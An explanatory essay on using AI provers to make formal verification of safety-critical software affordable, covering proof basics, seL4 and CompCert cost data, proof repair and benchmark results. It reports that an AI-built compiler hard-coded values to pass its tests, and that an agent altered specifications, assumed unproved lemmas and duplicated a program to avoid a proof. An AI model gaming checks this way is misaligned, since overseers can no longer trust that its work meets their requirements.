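# Can AI provers make formal verification of safety-critical AI software practical?

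## Proofs about programs, and the case for letting AI write them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof covers every input the program could receive. Alan Turing proved a small program correct on paper in 1949, and researchers have been building software to write and check such proofs since the late 1960s. But the proofs took so much expert labour that most of industry ignored formal verification, and only a few kinds of program were verified, such as compilers, operating system kernels and cryptographic code.

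AI systems have started to change that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is of particular interest to people who work on AI safety, because the software that runs, filters and confines AI systems is mostly ordinary software, and a proof about it would give stronger assurance than passing tests.

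### What a proof adds to testing

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A thousand passing tests show that the program works on a thousand inputs, and we have to extrapolate to the rest. The extrapolation is often sound and testing takes little effort, so nobody proposes to give it up, but tested programs still contain bugs. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that Csmith, a tool that generates test programs, found 79 bugs in the C compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof.

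Tests have a further weakness when an AI system writes the code, because the system can fit the code to the tests. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler, built by Anthropic with parallel AI agents, that hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. Hard-coding values for particular tests doesn't work against a proof that covers all inputs, though code can still exploit a badly chosen specification in other ways.

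### A small program and its proof

One example is a function, usually called clamp, that limits a number to a range. It might sit between a controller and a motor so that the motor never receives a speed outside its safe limits. Here is the program, with a specification below it.

```
clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x < lo then return lo
    else if x > hi then return hi
    else return x

requires   lo ≤ hi
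ensures    lo ≤ result ≤ hi
ensures    if lo ≤ x ≤ hi then result = x
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which the calling code must satisfy. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which the function guarantees in return: the result lies in the range, and a number already in the range comes back unchanged.

With 64-bit integers there are 2^192 possible inputs, about 6 × 10^57. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need some 10^41 years. The proof needs three cases, one for each branch of the program:

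- If x < lo, the result is lo. It lies in the range because lo ≤ lo, and because lo ≤ hi by the precondition. The second postcondition concerns only values of x inside the range, and this x is outside it, so there is nothing more to show.
- If x ≥ lo and x > hi, the result is hi, and the same reasoning applies with the two ends swapped.
- If neither test succeeds, then lo ≤ x ≤ hi and the result is x, so both postconditions hold at once.

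These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Each statement to be proved along the way, such as "lo lies in the range when x < lo", is called a proof obligation. If any obligation fails, the whole verification fails.

Suppose the programmer had forgotten the precondition. With lo = 5, hi = 3 and x = 4, the program returns 5, which is above hi. Trying to prove the program correct would have exposed the mistake, because the first case needs lo ≤ hi, which can't be proved without the precondition. De Moura counts this among the main benefits of writing proofs, since a wrong assumption shows up as a step that nobody can prove.

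A specification that is too weak produces no such warning. The two postconditions above also allow a program that returns lo when x is too high. A motor behind that program would drop to its minimum speed whenever the controller requested too high a speed, and the proof would still be valid. Two more lines would rule this out (if x < lo then result = lo; if x > hi then result = hi), but someone has to notice that they are missing. A specification error is a mismatch like this one, between what a specification requires and what people needed it to require.

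Most programs also contain loops, and no list of cases covers a loop that may run forever. Proofs about such loops use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the controller repeats this step forever: speed := clamp(speed + request, lo, hi). The invariant is lo ≤ speed ≤ hi. It holds at the start if the motor starts at a permitted speed, and each step preserves it because clamp only returns values in the range. By induction, it holds after any number of steps, whatever the requests were. In larger programs, much of the hard work is finding an invariant strong enough that every step preserves it.

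The reasoning so far treated numbers as mathematical integers, which have no largest member. On many machines, adding 100 to the largest 64-bit integer wraps around to a huge negative number. The clamp function would then return lo, and a request to accelerate would slow the motor to its minimum. A proof about running code therefore depends on a machine model, a formal description of how the processor, language or operating system behaves. Modeling a bigger system requires decisions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that someone has to settle whether memory allocation can fail and which operations are indivisible before anyone can prove anything about a queue that several processes share.

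### Proof assistants and the trusted base

A reader can check the clamp proof by eye, but the proof of a real program may run to many thousands of lines, and a reader would miss errors. Verification researchers therefore use a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that provides a formal language for writing specifications and proofs. The part of the assistant called the proof checker, or kernel, checks every step, and a proof that passes is a machine-checked proof.

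The kernel is small on purpose. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) gives the principle, known as the de Bruijn criterion, that a small checker should guarantee the correctness of everything in the system. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the early proof-checking system Automath in 1967. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is only several hundred lines long. Lean as a whole is a large program, with editors, code generators and search tools, but de Moura told Ben Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that users need to trust only the kernel to rely on a Lean proof. Finding a proof can take years of ingenuity or a great deal of computing, but checking one only requires mechanically confirming that each step follows from the rules.

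The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written, but it cannot check whether the statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the post's Lean version ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass the kernel, so the mistake would soon be noticed. If the mistake had instead made the statement easier to prove, a proof would have passed and the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

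The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For the motor controller, it includes the specification, the machine model, the proof checker (or kernel) and, unless someone has verified it too, the compiler that turns the source code into machine instructions. It does not include the proof itself or the proof's author. Kernels are programs and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how two rounds of trouble with Lean's kernel in August 2026 led Lean's developers to add four more kernels that can recheck a proof.

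### Steering a proof, or handing it to a solver

In the proof assistants Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the user decides how the argument goes, though the software automates many routine steps. The screen shows the current goal and the available hypotheses, the user picks a move ("split into cases", "apply this lemma"), and the goal changes.

Dafny, and Verus for the programming language Rust, work differently. The programmer annotates each function with requires and ensures lines like those under clamp. The tool derives the proof obligations from them and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that can decide many logical and arithmetical formulas automatically. For clamp, the programmer would have nothing more to do. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) shows a Verus lemma that no even number above 2 is prime, whose proof is left empty because the solver needs no hints.

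A person still has to help prove harder facts. *Verus* (2023) gives the example of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers and must never overflow a 64-bit integer. The argument relies on the sequence never decreasing, which requires a proof by induction that the solver cannot generate, so the programmer supplies it as a lemma. Until a proof is written, the programmer can put "admit()" in its place, and Verus accepts the obligation without proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) distinguishes two uses of this command. Some admits mark unfinished work and must be replaced with proofs before verification is complete. Others are kept on purpose as assumptions and belong to the trusted base.

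Solvers save labour but require more trust. Verus and Dafny have no small kernel that rechecks the solver's answer, so users must also trust the solver and the translation into its language. Ringer and colleagues mostly leave Dafny out of their survey because it does not meet the de Bruijn criterion. De Moura also objects that a bare pass or fail gives an AI system no guidance, and that solver-based proofs often break when the solver is updated. De Moura created Lean and so has a stake in this dispute, but also created Z3, the solver that Verus uses by default.

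### Narrow provers

An AI prover is an AI system that writes machine-checked proofs. In the basic design, the model writes a proof, and if the checker rejects it with an error message, the model revises it and tries again. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an elaborate agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that only alternated between a language model and the Lean proof checker solved the same nine, though at greater cost on the hardest.

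A narrow prover is an AI prover that outputs only proofs of statements fixed by others, and its users accept a proof only if the checker does. Such a system is appealing for safety because it gives no advice and takes no actions in the world, and a proof that fails the check is of no use.

The strongest AI provers of 2026 are mostly general models used to write proofs. Specialised models trained on proofs, which the term would have suggested a few years ago, still exist. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude, with no special training for theorem proving, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for inputs under one gibibyte. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq reports that a general coding agent wrote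 a 7,800-line Rocq proof in about four days, with occasional hints in plain English.

The British research agency ARIA has drawn the same conclusion. In November 2025 it cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI for this kind of work. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. According to Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, £18 million was moved from model training to tools. "Narrow" therefore now describes how a model is used more than what kind of model it is. The model that writes the proof could also write an email or an exploit, and only the setup around it restricts it to proofs.

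### The two halves of AI software

"AI software" covers two different things. One is the trained network, a large collection of numbers that a training process has adjusted until the outputs look right. No programmer wrote those numbers, and no part of the network corresponds to a line of code such as "if x < lo". The other is the ordinary code that loads the network, passes it inputs, filters its outputs, controls which files and tools it may use, and keeps logs.

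Formal verification developed around ordinary code, but a proof about such code can sometimes constrain a system whose neural network nobody understands. The clamp proof holds for every x, so even if x comes from a faulty or hostile network, the motor never receives a speed outside its limits. The proof does not show that the speed is sensible. In principle, we can also prove things about a network itself, because it is a mathematical function, so Ammann's programme plans to include networks in its models. But Ammann concedes that a direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach.

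### The argument in five premises

The case for AI provers as a route to verified, safety-critical AI software comes down to five premises.

1. **Writing proofs is most of the cost of verification.** In the original CompCert, Ringer and colleagues report, specifications and proofs together took up 87% of about 35,000 lines.
2. **AI can write the proofs cheaply.** This has to hold for the programs that matter, which are larger and messier than clamp.
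3. **The proof checker makes the prover's reliability irrelevant.** A prover may be wrong most of the time, or even malicious, and no harm follows, because a bad proof does not pass.
4. **People can state the properties that matter for safety.** "The speed stays in this range" is easy to write as a formula. "The system does not deceive its users" is not.
5. **They state them correctly.** The formula has to capture what its authors needed, including the cases they did not think of.

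The first two combine in a simple formula. If writing proofs accounts for a share p of the total cost, and AI makes that part k times cheaper, the new cost as a fraction of the old is (1 − p) + p/k. If proofs are 90% of the cost, making them a hundred times cheaper cuts the total to about a ninth. If they are only half the cost, the same improvement cuts the total to just over half.

*Prediction*, published by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann on 8 December 2025, clearly states the first three premises and forecasts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Proofs are laborious and require PhD-level training, and Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world can write them. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs therefore cost less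 than the proofs that would remove them, especially since users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs.

Kleppmann argued that language models change this calculation because they were already getting good at writing proofs. In late 2025 a specialist still had to guide them, but he expected full automation within a few years. He wrote that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He also expected demand for proofs to grow as AI writes more code, because people will want to stop reviewing it line by line. He thought the last barrier would then be cultural, with engineers slow to realise that the method had become practical.

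Two years earlier, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who were worried about advanced AI, had made a similar argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They proposed that a powerful AI should find the proofs of its own safety, or of another system's, while people need to understand only the specification and the checker. On whether safety can be specified at all, they argued that properties which are easy to state would already bring large gains. In his later talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called the everyday version "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI returns the program together with a proof.

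Kleppmann wrote that once proofs are automatic, the challenge will shift to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. Kleppmann still considered this progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof, and expected AI to help translate between English and formal language at a "manageable risk". Ammann gives the problem more weight, arguing that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of ARIA's programme exists to help people audit both.

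## What verification cost when people wrote the proofs

AI provers can greatly reduce the effort of verification only if most of that effort goes into writing proofs. The best evidence comes from seL4, the operating system kernel that Kleppmann used as an example, because its developers recorded how they spent their time. seL4 is a microkernel, a small core that allocates memory, processor time and access rights to programs and leaves everything else to them.

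### Where the effort on seL4 went

The first verified version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it. The group wrote 200,000 lines of Isabelle to verify 7,500 of the lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the machine.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each system call should do. The executable specification, which comes from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third is the C code. The team first proved that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and then that the C code does only what the executable one allows.

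*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) breaks down the effort, mostly from the team's own rough estimates:

| Work | Person-years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the kernel (Haskell prototype and C) | 2.2 | 10% |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 | 2% |
| Proof tools, libraries and general frameworks | 9 | 40% |
| Invariants | 6.4 | 28% |
| Rest of the proof | 4.6 | 20% |

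The figure for invariants is 80% of the eight person-years that the first proof step took, which is the share the team gives.

The 20 person-years that people usually quote for seL4 include nine for tools that a second project could reuse. The team expected verifying another kernel by the same method to take about six person-years, or eight including writing the kernel. Under a standard cost model, an ordinary, unverified kernel of this size would take four.

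Proof accounted for 48% of the cost of seL4 if we leave out the tools and 88% if we include them. For a second kernel, its share would be about 75%, which is probably the most useful figure for someone starting a project with existing tools.

Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) report in *CompCert* that CompCert, a verified C compiler, has 100,000 lines of Rocq and took six person-years. An earlier version had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. Of those lines, 76% were proof, 14% were the compiler and 10% defined what programs in each language mean. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code.

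Lines of proof are apparently a fair proxy for effort. Klein, Andronick and colleagues found in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017) that the effort on different parts of seL4 rose roughly in proportion to the lines of proof.

### What the shares include

The specifications took only seven person-months, but some of the work of getting them right was counted as proof effort. The first proof step led the team to make about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. An AI prover can detect that a step fails, but someone still has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

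The seL4 figures do not list the machine model separately. In CompCert, the closest equivalent is the 10% of lines that define the languages. The effort of building a model depends on how much it covers, and the seL4 model left out caches and the boot process, among other things. Projects can also share models. For its proof of another kernel, xv6, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) takes an existing model of the RISC-V processor and adds memory, devices and power failures.

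Invariants took up more than half of the kernel-specific proof effort for seL4. In the 1970s, the developers of UCLA Secure Unix spent five person-years on 90% of a kernel's specification and 20% of its proofs, and also concluded that invariants dominated the work. The seL4 figures do not separate finding an invariant from proving that every operation preserves it. An AI prover that needs people to supply the invariants would save less than the table suggests.

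Checking proofs takes computer time but very little human time. The seL4 team's software rechecks all the proofs after every change to the code and lists the ones that no longer pass.

### Why changing the code breaks proofs

Suppose an engineer adds an emergency stop to the motor controller from the previous section. The stop sets the speed to 0, but the lowest permitted speed, lo, is above 0. The invariant lo ≤ speed ≤ hi no longer holds after every step, so the engineer has to weaken it to "speed = 0, or lo ≤ speed ≤ hi". The engineer then has to prove that every other step preserves the new invariant, and recheck any proof elsewhere that relied on the speed being at least lo.

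In a kernel with m operations and n invariants, someone must prove that every operation preserves every invariant, which takes m × n proofs. A new operation adds n proofs, and a new invariant adds m.

The seL4 team found that the cost of a change depended much more on how many invariants it touched than on its length:

- Small local optimisations took about a day to write and two to three days to verify.
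- A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write, and updating the proof took less than a quarter of a person-month.
- Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify, about a third of the time that verification had taken up to then.
- Adding "reply capabilities", single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code but took a person-year to verify. The kernel now created and deleted permissions in the middle of other operations, which broke invariants that the team then had to repair and prove again for the whole kernel.

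On the other hand, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, a common reason for changes in other programs. The proofs kept growing as the team added features, platforms and security properties, and exceeded 600,000 lines by 2017.

### Whether AI can repair the proofs

Some proofs break even though the theorem is still true, because they refer to details of the code that have changed. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested this by reorganising programs and rechecking the old proofs unchanged. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, those by AI provers still passed after 43% of the reorganisations, compared with 11% for the benchmark's reference proofs. Adding one name to the proof, such as that of a new helper function, repaired 109 of the 139 failures on which the researchers tried it.

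Repairs that need new reasoning are harder, and early in 2026 AI systems still struggled with them. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes the repair process as slow and often circular, with one fix introducing another error. The model in that project had access to files and compiler messages but not to the state of the proof at each step.

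Later systems have done more. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an agent that fixes bugs in a verified compiler and updates the correctness proofs when a fix changes code they depend on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to help write the proof of xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof is 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and the project took 102 days. The project is strong evidence that agents can help build a proof of an entire kernel, but weaker evidence about how much work it takes to keep such a proof up to date.

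*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) reports more modest results from a smaller controlled test. The researchers gave the model GPT-6 Astra three attempts to prove each of twelve updates to short Python functions, and ran every case twice. It succeeded in 14 of 24 trials when it had the old proofs and in 10 of 24 without them. The gap was wider on the first attempt, with 12 successes against 5. The model would probably succeed more often if it had more than three attempts.

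An agent that has to make a proof pass may change the statement it is supposed to prove. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes building a small logic solver in Rocq with an AI agent writing all the proofs. The agent was good at updating the proofs when the code changed, which Spiwack calls one of the most painful jobs for people. But it also altered specifications, assumed lemmas without proving them, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a change to it was correct. *CAPRI* (2026) partly addresses this problem for Isabelle by using a separate program to check that each repair has edited only the parts of the file that the developer allowed the agent to edit.

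### How much cheaper proofs lower the total

The previous section gave the new cost as a fraction of the old, (1 − p) + p/k, where p is proof's share of the old cost and k is how many times cheaper AI makes proof. With p = 0.8 and k = 100, the fraction is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, so the total cost falls by a factor of 4.8. Work other than proof then makes up 96% of the remaining cost, so making proof another ten times cheaper would raise the factor only to 5.0.

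The table shows the factor by which the total cost falls for other values of p:

| Share of proof in total cost | Proofs 10 times cheaper | Proofs 100 times cheaper | Proofs free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (seL4, AI writes only the proofs) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 75% (a second kernel) | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 88% (seL4, AI also builds the tools) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

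For the second kernel, a hundredfold reduction in proof effort would cut the total from eight person-years to about 2.1, barely more than the two it takes to write the kernel. The total would fall only by about a factor of four, but nearly all the work added by verification would be gone.

The savings could be larger for bigger systems. Klein and colleagues found that the length of a specification grows in proportion to the code, while the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If the quadratic pattern held for whole systems, doubling the size of the second kernel would increase the proof work from six person-years to 24 and the other work from two to four. Proof would then make up 86% of the effort, and reducing proof effort a hundredfold would cut the total by a factor of 6.6. This is an extrapolation, since the quadratic pattern comes from individual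 lemmas and the researchers had not yet built a model that predicts the effort a whole project takes.

The formula also assumes that AI reduces the work of every proof by the same factor. *RAIN* (2026) notes that one AI system proved about 77% of a set of seL4 theorems but only about 20% of those whose original proofs were longer than ten lines. If p is 0.8 and people still have to do half of the proof work by hand, the total falls by a factor of at most 1.7, however little work the other half takes. The xv6 project suggests that newer agents can handle long proofs too, though Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications.

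### Who paid for verification

Kleppmann argued that verified software was rare because bugs usually cost developers less than proofs. But verification could save money for buyers who already needed high assurance. The seL4 team put the total cost of writing and verifying its kernel at about $3.1 million, or $362 per line of code. The industry's rule of thumb for the second-highest level of Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme, was $1,000 per line. (The team's 2009 paper gave this figure as $10,000, which the team later called an "embarrassing typo".) However, Klein and colleagues estimated that verification was about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering.

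The early users were therefore in defence and aviation. Boeing's unmanned helicopter flew with seL4 in a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Attackers with full control of a Linux system on its mission computer could not break out to affect the critical parts. Airbus tried CompCert on an entire flight control program. Engineers had often switched off compiler optimisations in the most critical aviation software for fear of compiler bugs, and a verified compiler let them use optimised code. CompCert has been on sale since 2015, but French public research bodies paid for its early development.

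Kernels and compilers also spread the cost of a proof over many users. The seL4 team designed a general-purpose kernel so that one proof would serve many systems. A company that writes software for its own use has nobody to share the cost with and may change the program every week. It also needs to know the price in advance, and Klein and colleagues point out that verification teams had no reliable way to quote one.

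*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to people having to write the proofs by hand. Spiwack's experience suggests that automating the proofs is not always enough. The agent wrote all the proofs for the logic solver, and the project went much faster than if Spiwack had written the program and its proofs by hand. But Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, would probably have finished sooner by writing the program without any proofs. Much of the time went into the specification, including a 50-line invariant that Spiwack at first got wrong.

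## How AI provers build proofs of code, and how often they succeed

How much AI lowers the cost of verification depends on what share of the proof work it can do and at what price. Researchers usually measure this one proof obligation at a time. They give an AI prover a statement about some software, without its proof, and ask for a proof that the checker accepts. In 2026 the best systems proved more than 90% of the obligations on several benchmarks, often for about a dollar or less per obligation. They did much worse on long proofs and on whole repositories.

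### One obligation from the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel function hex2bin converts hexadecimal text, such as "4f", into bytes. Its loop reads two characters at a time and moves a pointer, src, forward by two. Anyone verifying the function has to show that src never falls below osrc, the address where it started. This invariant holds at the start because the two addresses are equal. They must also show that each pass through the loop preserves it, meaning that if osrc ≤ src, then osrc ≤ src + 2.

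A person sees this at once, but an AI prover receives the obligation in a much less readable form. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, show that the verification tool Frama-C turns it into nearly thirty lines of formulas about integer ranges, bit shifts and memory regions, with the variables renamed. Their prover, LemmaNet, deals with it in these steps:

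1. The model reads the C code and restates the obligation in simple terms. Here p ≤ q means that p and q lie in the same block of memory and that p comes no later in the block than q. The model proves this simple version, but only as a guide, since nobody has shown that it matches the C code.
2. The model compares the simple version with Frama-C's formula and proposes two lemmas to connect them. The "same-block" lemma states that if p ≤ q, then p and q lie in the same block. The "shift" lemma states that if p and q lie in the same block, p ≤ q and k ≥ 0, then p ≤ q + k.
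3. The model proves both lemmas, and Rocq checks the proofs.
4. The model applies the shift lemma to Frama-C's formula, with p = osrc, q = src and k = 2. This replaces the goal with three smaller ones: osrc and src lie in the same block, osrc ≤ src, and 2 ≥ 0.
5. The same-block lemma settles the question about the block, the invariant supplies osrc ≤ src, and 2 ≥ 0 is arithmetic. No goals remain, so Rocq accepts the proof.

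When the checker rejects a step, the model reads the error and tries something else. For one proof obligation from the Linux scheduler, LemmaNet had to show that if the program may read the address a, it may also read a + 0. It tried a lemma about equal addresses, which didn't apply. It then proposed a new lemma, that adding zero to a readable address keeps it readable, and used it to finish the proof.

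### Errors, repairs and shared lemmas

A prover's repairs depend on the information it gets from a failure. Rocq ordinarily reports only the first error in a file, and the message may state only that it "found no subterm matching" some pattern, without showing the goal or hypotheses at that point. The agent in *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) queries Rocq just before the failing line to recover the goal and hypotheses, and temporarily skips the broken part of the proof to find later errors. With both additions, 91% of attempts succeeded, up from 87%, and the cost fell by a quarter on obligations that the agent could solve with or without them.

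RAIN's model also searches for lemmas itself. Many older systems gave the model a fixed number of lemmas that resembled the goal, which could leave out a lemma the proof needed. RAIN's model can search the project again after an error shows what is missing.

Proving a larger program correct requires some way to share lemmas between obligations. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer et al., 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, which keeps a graph of which proofs depend on which lemmas. One proved lemma can then serve several obligations, and a false one invalidates only the proofs that used it. For each group of goals, a model selects whether to run conventional automation, write a proof, propose a lemma or review a failed attempt. The reviewer tries concrete values to check whether the goal is false. On a test of 30 problems, turning off lemma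 proposals raised the cost by 42%, and the system failed to solve three problems that the full version could solve.

### Searching one step at a time

Some provers build a proof one step at a time and explore many alternatives. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a prover, built for seL4. In each round it takes up to five unfinished proofs, uses a small language model to generate 128 possible next steps for each, and runs them in Isabelle. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the prover substitutes real lemmas with similar names.

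Conventional tools then discard new goals that duplicate earlier ones or have a counterexample. For one theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44% led to duplicate goals, and 52% of the rest led to goals with counterexamples, leaving about 27% worth pursuing.

The prover ranks the surviving goals by how probable the model considered the steps that led there. For a path of L steps with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the score is

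(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L.

Each extra step makes the sum more negative, so without the division by L the search would favour short paths. For example, a path of two steps with probability 0.5 each has a sum of −1.39, while a path of one step with probability 0.3 has a sum of −1.20, so the one-step path would rank higher. Dividing by L gives scores of −0.69 and −1.20, so the two-step path ranks higher because the model was more confident at each step.

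If the search runs out of attempts, the prover passes the 16 best remaining goals to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends goals to conventional solvers. Sledgehammer often can't prove the original goal but can prove what is left after a few good steps.

It is not clear that this kind of search beats an agent that keeps working on one proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, compared the two on 423 Lean tasks. Branching into several agents solved more of the moderately hard tasks with fewer tokens, but the single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where uninterrupted work mattered most.

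### Training with the checker's verdict as reward

Developers can also use a proof checker to train a model. The model attempts a proof, the checker returns 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. People don't have to grade the attempts, so the model can train on as many statements as the developers can supply.

In a common form of this training, called reinforcement learning, each attempt gets a weight of r − b, where r is the reward (1 for a proof, 0 for a failure) and b is the model's average reward on that statement. Suppose the model proves a statement once in ten attempts, so b = 0.1. The successful attempt gets a weight of 0.9, which makes its steps more likely, and each failure gets −0.1. If all ten attempts fail or all ten succeed, r equals b, so every weight is 0 and the model doesn't change. Training therefore needs statements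 that the model can prove sometimes but not always.

A simpler variant, expert iteration, keeps the accepted proofs, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats with the improved model. Yao's thesis traces its use in Lean to OpenAI, where researchers had earlier trained a prover called GPT-f. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof added a second network that estimates how promising an unfinished proof is, to guide a tree search. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Several open models then followed the same approach.

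The specialised seL4 provers learned mainly by imitating people. He et al. split 26,081 human proofs into 181,887 pairs, each containing a goal and the step a person took next. Two small models proved 0.0% and 0.1% of the test obligations before this training, and 60% and 57% afterwards, even without Sledgehammer. The researchers suggest adding the proofs the search finds to the training data, which would turn this into expert iteration.

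### Success rates on single obligations

The seL4 prover of He and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, proved 77.6% of its test obligations but few of those with long proofs. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. The human proofs of the obligations that the full prover solved made up only 36% of the proof lines in the test. Since effort roughly follows lines of proof, the prover would save about 36% of the proof work. If proof is 75% of a project's cost, as for a second kernel like seL4, that would cut the total cost by about 27%.

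*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a smaller setup called AutoReal. Its model has seven billion parameters, so a company can run it on its own machines. The model writes a whole proof without feedback from Isabelle along the way. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 obligations (52%) with up to 256 attempts each, and 37% with up to five. However, the researchers gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, so these results don't measure whether it can find them itself. Finding them is a large part of the work, since the model proved 57 of a subset of 105 obligations with this help and only 24 without it.

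Agents built on stronger general models did better. With the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAIN proved 91 of 100 obligations from Rocq projects in a single run. With GPT-5.4, 93% of RAIN's attempts succeeded, compared with 95% for OpenAI's general coding agent Codex using the same model. RAIN's specialised tools mainly saved money, about 17% in that comparison.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, proved harder lemmas, including all 4,257 in the four core modules of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs. The agent chose its own approach and had up to thirty tries per lemma. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries.

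AI provers' success rates vary widely on proof obligations that tools generate from programs. LemmaNet, using GPT-5.2 with a limit of ten minutes or 100 steps, proved 364 of 941 obligations from C programs. It proved 46% of one set, mostly from small programs, and 22% of the other, from projects such as the Linux kernel and an X.509 certificate parser. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, tested an agent called AoA on obligations from compact but difficult programs in the verification tool Why3. With GPT-5.5, it proved 89% of them.

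Single-function benchmarks are now almost solved. CoCo-Prover proved every problem in CLEVER and VERINA, and up to 94% in AlgoVeri. Yao's thesis reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of tasks that required writing both the code and the proof, with up to 50 model calls per task. More capable models have come out since these experiments, so current success rates are probably higher.

| System | Model | Obligations | Proved | Cost |
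|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoReal | Own model, 7 billion parameters | 660 from seL4 | 52% | Runs locally |
| He and colleagues | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | About 2,800 from seL4 | 78% | Runs locally |
| LemmaNet | GPT-5.2 | 941 from C programs | 39% | $0.48 to $1.20 per obligation |
| RAIN | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 from Rocq projects | 90% of attempts | $0.014 per attempt |
| RAIN | GPT-5.4 | The same 100 | 93% of attempts | $0.52 per attempt |
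| AoA | GPT-5.5 | About 280 from Why3 programs | 89% | $3.90 per proof |
| CoCo-Prover | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 189 in VERINA | 100% | $0.42 per proof |
| CoCo-Prover | GPT-5.6-Terra | 189 in VERINA | 100% | $1.30 per proof |

The rows are not a ranking, because the obligations differ so much in difficulty and the costs cover different things. RAIN's costs are averages over obligations that it and a rival agent each proved at least once, so they leave out any that RAIN never proved. If LemmaNet's averages include its failures, each proof it found cost about $1 on the first set of programs and $5.50 on the second.

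### Why whole repositories are harder

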